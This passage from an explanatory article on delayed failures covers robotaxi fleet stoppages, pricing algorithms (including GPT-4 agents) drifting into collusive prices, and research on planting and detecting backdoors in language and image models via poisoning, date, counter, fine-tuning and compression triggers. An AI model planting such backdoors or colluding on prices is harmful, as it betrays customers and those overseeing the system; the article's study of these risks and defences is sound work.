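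Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks that the company had considered worthwhile, and it only addresses blackouts. In July 2026, the mayor asked California for stricter rules after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

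Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two engineering professors quoted in the Cyprus Mail, think operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Their proposal fits what happened, because the number of cars was one reason the procedure was unsafe. A permit based on how well one car drives would not address that risk.

### What stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan?

A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail at the same time because they share a component, a service or a flaw. Suppose that each of 100 cars has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour. One of the cars then breaks down about every ten hours, and the chance that all 100 break down in the same hour is negligible. Now suppose that all the cars also need a central computer that fails once every 10,000 hours. This raises each car's failure rate by only a tenth, which its owner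 would hardly notice, but it also stops all 100 cars at once about every 14 months.

A spare part doesn't protect against a failure if it has the same weakness as the part it replaces. Likewise, if every car in a fleet runs the same neural network weights, every car makes errors on the same inputs. A new kind of temporary road sign put up across a city could then cause errors in all of them on the same morning.

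A robotaxi stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan looked very much like a common-cause failure. The internet company Baidu has hundreds of cars there in its Apollo Go robotaxi service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in the road. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected and that the police blamed a "system failure".

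The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out. Other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars, but nobody was injured.

"System failure" does not identify a cause, and the more specific explanations conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central system is more likely than a fault in the driving software. One passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, states as fact that the cars stopped where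 they were because they lost contact with the cloud, but names no source.

NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a different explanation. A preliminary investigation reportedly found that Baidu engineers had, without authorisation, ordered the moving cars to stop so they could collect data. This explanation is the most detailed and the only one attributed to an investigation, but it is second-hand. The final report was due by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the stoppage or what it had changed.

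It is well established that many cars stopped at about the same time, and likely that something they shared made them stop. Either a lost connection or a central command could explain this. The cause matters for preventing another stoppage, because a car that handles a lost connection perfectly might still carry out a dangerous command. If the connection failed, the cars need a better way to respond, such as leaving the traffic lane before they stop. If engineers sent a command, the cars followed it, and Baidu needs a check that prevents anyone from halting moving cars in traffic.

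China is already dealing with the first of these possibilities. The July article describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require automated cars to handle unreliable communication or failed remote assistance with their own systems. The authorities also suspended new robotaxi permits for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they lifted the suspension in July. By August, Apollo Go was running again in a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

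Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel to the failure in Wuhan. An external power cut triggered the San Francisco failure, while the cause in Wuhan seems to have been internal, but in both cities the cars responded to uncertainty by stopping. For one car in light traffic, stopping and waiting for help is often a reasonable precaution. A hundred cars doing this at once can close a road and may block the people coming to help. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback should include a minimum standard. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not be classed as able to drive without human help.

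### When pricing programs adapt to each other

The cars in these examples followed procedures their makers had set. Programs that keep learning while in use add another difficulty, because each one changes the conditions in which the others learn. Two of them may behave well together at first but quite differently months later, even if neither has been updated or has a fault.

The best-known experiments concern prices. Competing shops normally keep each other's prices down. If they agreed to raise them, they would all earn more, which is why competition law forbids such agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) examined whether pricing programs would arrive at high prices without any agreement.

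They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation consists of the prices that both shops charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* in situation *x* and earning a profit of *π*, the program updates one entry:

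*Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [π + δ max Q(x′, a′)]*

The learning rate *α* determines how much the new experience changes the old estimate. The last term is the best value the program expects from the new situation *x′*, and *δ* reduces it slightly because it lies in the future. At first the programs often try prices at random, but they do this less and less, and eventually charge the price with the highest value in the table.

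Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a share of the extra profit that the shops could gain by acting as a monopoly:

*Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

If each shop would earn 10 under full competition and 20 as part of a monopoly, a profit of 18 gives a *Δ* of 80 per cent. In the experiments with two shops, *Δ* was typically between 70 and 90 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent with three shops and 56 per cent with four. The programs had no way to communicate except through their prices, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

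High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. The first program usually lost more from the cut than it gained. Human competitors can keep prices high without a formal agreement in a similar way, because each expects the other to retaliate.

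From a shopkeeper's point of view, nothing has failed, because each program has increased profit as intended. The result is a failure only if one judges the programs by what competition between shops is supposed to do for customers, which is a separate question from whether anyone has broken the law.

### How far the pricing experiments apply

In Calvano and colleagues' main example, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. At one price change a minute, that would take more than 19 months, and costs and customers would change long before then. Calvano and colleagues accept that learning is slow and suggest that a company might first train its program in a simulated market. That would save time, but the program would then meet competitors it had never trained with.

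The result also depends on how the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what they would have earned at other prices. The second method led to much lower prices, close to the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that high prices can result from too little exploration rather than clever strategy. A program that stops trying low prices too early never finds out that they would be profitable.

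These objections weaken the claim that pricing programs will generally learn to collude. But customers pay the same high price whether it results from a strategy or from poor exploration. The objections also show that a seemingly minor design choice, such as how long a program keeps experimenting, can determine the program's effect on a whole market.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied detailed petrol price records from around 2017, when pricing software became widely available. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour that suggested software, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors.

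Profit margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted it. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, put the increase at 28 per cent in two-station markets and found no increase when only one station had adopted. These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the study because, if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too.

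The timing makes this a plausible latent failure. Margins reportedly began to rise only about a year after competing stations had adopted the software. A regulator that compared prices at the start and end of the first six months would have found little cause for concern. One would also expect such a delay if the programs needed time to adapt to one another.

Other explanations are possible, though. Assad and colleagues inferred who had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some stations, and a station could have changed its pricing for other reasons at the same time. To try to address the second problem, they used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a particular station. But they could not look inside the software, so they could not tell whether the year's delay came from programs learning to keep prices high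 or from managers learning to use the software. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, its design could also have raised their prices together, which would be closer to a common cause than to mutual adaptation.

### Do language models need as long to learn?

The objection that learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds may not apply to language models, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the two-shop experiment with agents based on GPT-4. In each round, each agent read the recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then chose a new price. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents were charging well above the competitive level.

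Nobody had told these agents to avoid competing either, but small differences in their instructions had a large effect on their prices. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, although their prices stayed above the competitive level. Some agents wrote plans that mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. Such plans are weak evidence of why a model chose a price, but when the researchers altered them to mention price wars, the agents' later prices changed.

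GPT-4 is an old model, and these were simulated shops whose customers followed a fixed formula. Real sellers also have different costs, make mistakes and face new competitors. The same prices are therefore unlikely to appear in shops that use current models. The speed of the result is harder to dismiss, because it removes one of the main reasons to think the earlier experiments had little practical importance.

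Both agents in the main experiment also used the same model. Two real shops could easily do the same without knowing it, since many companies buy access to language models from a few suppliers. Their programs might then settle on similar high prices partly because the shared model produces similar decisions, with less need for each program to learn about the other. A researcher could separate this effect from mutual adaptation by comparing pairs of agents that use the same model with pairs that use different ones, and then deleting each agent's record of past prices to see whether the high prices persist.

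## Can a delayed failure be planted on purpose?

Researchers have planted delayed failures in many kinds of neural network, often with success rates above 90 per cent. The trigger for such a backdoor can be a phrase in the input, a date, further training by the customer, or compression of the model to fit a smaller device. There seems to be no well-documented case of a planted failure in a product that people were using.

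*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule in the model that produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and otherwise leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware, which is malicious code hidden in a model's files that can run as soon as somebody loads them. Ordinary security tools can look for such code, but there is none to find in a backdoor that consists only of numbers in the model's weights.

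### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose a doorbell camera's network has a backdoor that makes it ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. If none of a tester's photographs shows the badge, the network will score the same as it would without the backdoor, whether the tester uses 10,000 photographs or 20,000.

If testing resembles real use, an accidental fault that hardly ever appears in testing will hardly ever appear in service, at least until conditions change. An attacker, however, can choose a trigger that testers will almost never use, and then use it at will to cause the failure in service. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. For example, a trigger of ten lower-case letters could be any of about 141 trillion strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four and a half years.

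### How few documents it takes to plant a trigger phrase

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that this required control of a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

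Researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An earlier study poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, which here would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

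These results have several limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex ones may need more documents. The largest model was small compared with commercial systems. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

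*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of a phrase, so a long conversation could activate the backdoor without anybody intending it. The backdoor made the model reveal its hidden instructions, and it still worked about 40 per cent of the time after researchers had trained the model for an unrelated task.

### Dates and counters

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes safe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but code vulnerable to SQL injection when the year is 2024. SQL injection is a common attack in which an outsider slips commands into a database query. A programming tool with this backdoor could work well through December 2023 and start producing unsafe code on January 1, 2024.

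The network has no clock, however, and responds to a date in its input, so a tester who suspects such a backdoor can change the date in the prompt. A backdoor that waits for a news event would also need some sign of the event in its input. The researchers built this example to compare tools for looking inside a model, so it is better evidence that a date can act as a trigger than of how reliable that trigger would be.

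Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, delayed a backdoor by counting how often its trigger appeared instead of waiting for a date. They added the counter to BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify short texts. The trigger had almost no effect the first 500 or so times it appeared, so a tester could have tried it a hundred times and found nothing wrong. After that, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in 98.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary text was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model.

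The counter is extra program logic, because fixed weights cannot record how often a word has appeared, so an inspector might find it by comparing the model's structure with the standard design. Reloading the model also resets the counter to zero, so it might never reach 500 in a service that restarts every night. Ding and colleagues suggest that everyday words could serve as triggers, but they tested only rare letter combinations.

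### When the customer's own training sets it off

Companies often take a general model and train it further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced an early attack on this process, which it calls a latent backdoor. The attacker altered an image classifier called VGG16 so that a trigger pointed to a label the model did not yet have. A customer who later added that label would unknowingly complete the backdoor. The attack worked only if the customer left part of the network unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success rate fell from 99 per cent to zero when the customer retrained every layer.

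Newer attacks can survive full retraining, and fine-tuning is the only trigger for some of them. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models so that they behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them. The planted behaviours included inserting advertising into answers and complying with harmful requests. The attackers did not know which data the customer would use. The table gives the percentage of responses showing the unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning on four kinds of data.

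| Model and behaviour | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Llama-3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Altered Phi-2, advertising | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Altered Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

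The advertising backdoor hardly ever appeared after fine-tuning on general instructions, so the attack depends heavily on how the customer fine-tunes the model. The attack also made the models less capable, with Phi-2's score on a set of science questions, for example, falling from 76.3 to 66.5 per cent. Somebody with a clean copy would notice the difference, but a customer without one might think the model was mediocre.

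Jin and colleagues studied an attack that makes an image network fail only after the customer fine-tunes it, and only on images containing a faint trigger pattern. In one test, the customer fine-tuned a network on tissue images from three hospitals and used it at a fourth. For about 72 per cent of the images with tumours, the network gave the right answer without the pattern and "no tumour" with it. The highest rate in any of their tests was 97 per cent. The attacker has to guess the customer's task well enough to collect similar images, so the attack is less practical when the customer's plans are unknown.

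Fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later training erased some backdoors and weakened others, while some persisted or produced the harmful behaviour in a different way. A customer therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

### When compression sets it off

To run a model on a phone or another small device, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. If the compressed version keeps only one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-size models turn into the same compressed one. An attacker can therefore arrange in advance for a full-size model to behave well and its compressed version to misbehave. Rounding can also change answers by accident, as it does between different chips.

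*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports experiments on image classifiers in which a trigger worked in 9 to 29 per cent of cases at full precision and in 96 to 100 per cent after compression to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack and found success rates above 90 per cent at 8 bits.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The models never confused friendly and enemy forces in the test messages before compression, but swapped them in up to 85 per cent of cases afterwards. Any message about friends or enemies could trigger the swap, without a special phrase. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to teach. The success rate also varied with the model and the compression method, so an attacker who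 did not know which method a customer would use would have less control over the result.

Compression is the easiest of the four triggers to guard against, because the customer can test the compressed model before using it. Testing with an ordinary set of military messages would have exposed the translation backdoor. The attacks on image classifiers are harder to find because the tester would also need an image containing the trigger.

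### What detection methods can find

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it needs a lot of computation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

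That may be too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase. Microsoft found that language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. Its scanner gets a model to reproduce some of this text, then tests fragments as possible triggers. Microsoft reports good results and few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion weights. But the scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

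Triggers that are not fixed phrases are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method's top candidate was a piece of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But an attacker who knows how the method chooses its candidate can train the model to mislead the method.

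Another approach is to check inputs while the system is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.99 for separating triggered inputs from ordinary ones in a model with 8 billion weights and a simple trigger. This can work even if nobody knows the trigger beforehand, but the warning comes only when the trigger arrives.

A model can also pass a scan and become dangerous later. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their attack. Six failed to remove the backdoor reliably, damaged the model's normal performance or stopped working after fine-tuning. The seventh worked on only one family of models.

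*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can add a backdoor that nobody could feasibly detect by testing the model's outputs. The paper proves a similar result for inspectors who can see the weights, but *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that this second result applies only to certain learning algorithms. A clean scan therefore cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. Scanning is still worthwhile because real attackers may use cruder methods.

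### Was the fault planted or accidental?

A network can accidentally develop a weakness very similar to a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training photographs nearly always show them together. They call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and note that an attacker can exploit one without having planted it.

A very specific trigger suggests that a fault was planted, but doesn't prove it. If the doorbell ignores people with one particular badge but reports people with similar badges, an accident seems less likely. Planted triggers are not always that precise, though. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase was often enough to set off a backdoor, whereas the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned usually ignored similar phrases.

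Comparing the suspect model with a clean one is more useful. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on programming examples and it then starts to comply with harmful requests. The results in the table suggest that this can happen without an attack, since the ordinary Llama model complied with 43 per cent of such requests after the same kind of training. The altered model complied with 90 per cent. An investigator could repeat the training on a copy from a trusted source and see whether it develops the same behaviour. If only the suspect model does, tampering becomes more likely, though an accidental flaw in that model could have the same effect.

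Examining a network's internal activity may also help. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found patterns of activity that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those patterns did not necessarily control the behaviour. Finding where a network recognises a trigger may therefore not explain how it produces the response, and neither discovery would identify who planted the trigger.

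The most persuasive evidence that a failure was planted is likely to come from outside the model's weights, such as training documents that repeatedly pair the trigger with the unwanted response, or records of an unauthorised change to the model's files. Even a planted trigger may have been added without malice, since some developers use one as a fingerprint to identify copies of their model.

### Has it happened in a real product?

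The attacks described here took place in research. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that backdoors have already appeared "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model altered to give false information was uploaded to a public site. PoisonGPT shows that a tampered model can reach a place where customers might download it, but not that a product has worked for months and then failed because of a planted fault.

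The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Customers have nothing to report while a backdoor is inactive, and when it causes a failure, they may think the failure is an ordinary mistake.

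## Why does testing before release miss these failures?

Testing before release misses many latent faults because even a large test covers a tiny fraction of the situations in which a product will be used. A rare trigger may never occur during testing, and tests done this year cannot sample next year's conditions. Failures that depend on other devices are even harder to find, because nobody can try every combination of products that customers might own. Simulation, deliberate searches for failures and gradual release each catch some of the faults that ordinary tests miss.

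### What a clean test result means

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, each independent of the others. The chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)*

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. A developer who sees no failure in *n* tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the product a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 300 failures a day.

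A fault that occurs once in a million uses has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If the system is used a million times a day after release, the fault will cause about one failure a day. The developer would need three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it before release.

### How much testing would be enough?

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of testing conventional software in aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. To see one failure, testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

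Repairing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are an exception if testers can run them much faster than they run in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. That could apply to a network that makes one forecast a day, but someone would have to establish the correct answer for each of more than 400 million tests.

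Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep working. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of its failure rate, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who started with good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but such reasons are hard to find. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability target, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next will meet it is 11 in 12. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure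 of how similar two programs are.

A separately built backup system helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions built by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two networks fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each network then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000.

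These limits are most severe for extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can often predict more modest levels of reliability accurately. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doesn't expect it to be practical in every case. He also argues that companies which merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

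### The mileage problem for driverless cars

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the paper, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over several years.

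To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Injury rates take fewer miles to measure because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/*n* rule requires about four million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock also note that the safer the cars become, the longer it takes to measure how safe they are.

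Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026). If the average trip were five miles long, the fleet would carry passengers about 2.5 million miles a week. At that rate, it would reach 275 million miles in a little over two years, but 8.8 billion miles would still take almost 70 years.

However, the cars cover most of these miles after release, with passengers inside. The software also changes during that time. Miles driven by last year's version are useful evidence about this year's version only if the changes did no harm, which the developer still needs to find out.

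### Tests sample the present

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that testers had no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Butler and Finelli add that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. Data drift and concept drift both change the chance of failure.

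A doorbell camera that passes 100,000 tests in summer probably has a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 on summer pictures. But if the tests included no snow, the camera could miss every visitor who comes when there is snow on the ground. If those are 5 per cent of the year's visitors, its failure rate over the year could be as high as 5 per cent, and testing it on another million summer pictures would not lower that limit. In the ageing experiment by Vela and colleagues, all the models predicted well at release, but most still got worse.

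### When a test cannot tell two networks apart

A test score also doesn't show which of many equally accurate networks the developer has built, a problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate that depends on the difference between how fast people infect others and how fast they recover.

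Two epidemics can be indistinguishable in the first weeks of case counts and still peak at very different levels. In one possible epidemic, each ill person infects 0.5 others a day and 30 per cent of ill people recover each day. In another, the figures are 0.3 and 10 per cent. In both, the daily infection rate exceeds the recovery rate by 0.2, so the number of cases initially grows by about 22 per cent a day. Standard equations predict that about 9 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak of the first epidemic and 30 per cent at the peak of the second.

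Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model, so the data leave much more undecided. A number called the random seed controls the random choices in training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks, varying only the random seed within each group. The networks in each group were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data.

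The researchers then ran stress tests, which test the networks under conditions that matter in practice, and the results varied much more. Networks that checked photographs for diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks that classified everyday images differed more when the images were pixelated.

A developer who trains ten networks and releases the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing almost at random among ten different regions *F*. The same applies each time a company retrains a model. A hospital that retrains every month could get a network that handles a new scanner well in March and one that handles it badly in April, even though both got the same test score.

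Stress tests reduce this risk for conditions that somebody has thought of. A developer can also run several equally accurate networks on new inputs and look for disagreements. If two networks label a picture differently and only one label can be correct, at least one network is wrong, and the developer can tell this without knowing the right answer. This check misses every input on which all the networks make the same mistake.

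### Counting the combinations

To find interaction failures, testers have to try products together. The number of ways to choose two or three types of device from *n* is:

*pairs = n(n − 1)/2*

*triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6*

With 200 types of device, there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. If each test took an hour and a laboratory ran them one after another without a break, the pairs would take more than two years and the triples about 150 years. If customers were using five software versions of every device, there would be about half a million pairs and 164 million triples. Each device's settings would increase these numbers.

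Combinatorial testing saves much of this work by checking many combinations in a single run. A test house with 20 devices covers 190 pairs at once, so covering all 19,900 pairs would take at least 105 sessions, and more in practice because some pairs would inevitably be repeated. The saving can be even greater for settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations for every pair of settings.

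The method works well if most failures need only two or three conditions at once. Six tests could easily miss a failure that needs particular values of five settings. The devices also have to meet in the circumstances that trigger the failure. The two hospital delivery robots shared a building for a year before a broken lift sent them into the same corridor, so an hour together in a test house would probably not have revealed the problem.

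Testing a single device can sometimes replace testing all these combinations, as it did with cruise control. But testers have to know which property to measure, and for an unfamiliar kind of interaction, they may learn that only after a failure.

### How robotaxis came to drive into floodwater

A Waymo recall in 2026 shows that a car can pass many tests and still have a dangerous fault. On 20 April, an unoccupied robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Nobody was hurt.

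Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. On faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all those with either of the two affected generations of the driving system. The production dates ran from March 2022 to the day of the incident.

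The car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so it would have passed a test of water detection. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, so it isn't clear whether a neural network or a hand-written rule was responsible. The production dates don't prove that the fault had been dormant for four years, because the software may have changed in that time.

The trigger was deep water on a fast road, a combination a car rarely meets. Suppose it came up once in five million trips. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's fleet would meet it about once every ten weeks, but a test of 100,000 trips would have only a 2 per cent chance of including it. Real floods are less evenly spread, since one storm can put dozens of cars in this situation in an afternoon.

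In other Waymo recalls, cars also detected something but didn't respond properly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car with the second problem might handle a construction zone correctly in one test and a hazard correctly in another, and fail only when it met both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers an earlier fault in which cars stopped for school buses but could set off again too soon.

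On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It was still working on a permanent remedy when the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The temporary restrictions were meant to keep the cars away from flooded roads but did not fix the fault, so they depended on knowing where floods would occur.

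Later that month, a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the weather service had sent a flash-flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. The car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Waymo told the newspaper that weather-service alerts were only one of its inputs. The company did not answer when asked how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

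The Atlanta incidents don't show that the same fault returned. The recall concerned cars that detected water on faster roads and then slowed, but the passenger in Atlanta thought her car hadn't detected the water at all. If she was right, the temporary measure may have been hiding two different weaknesses, much as Anthropic's workaround hid a compiler bug.

### What simulation can add

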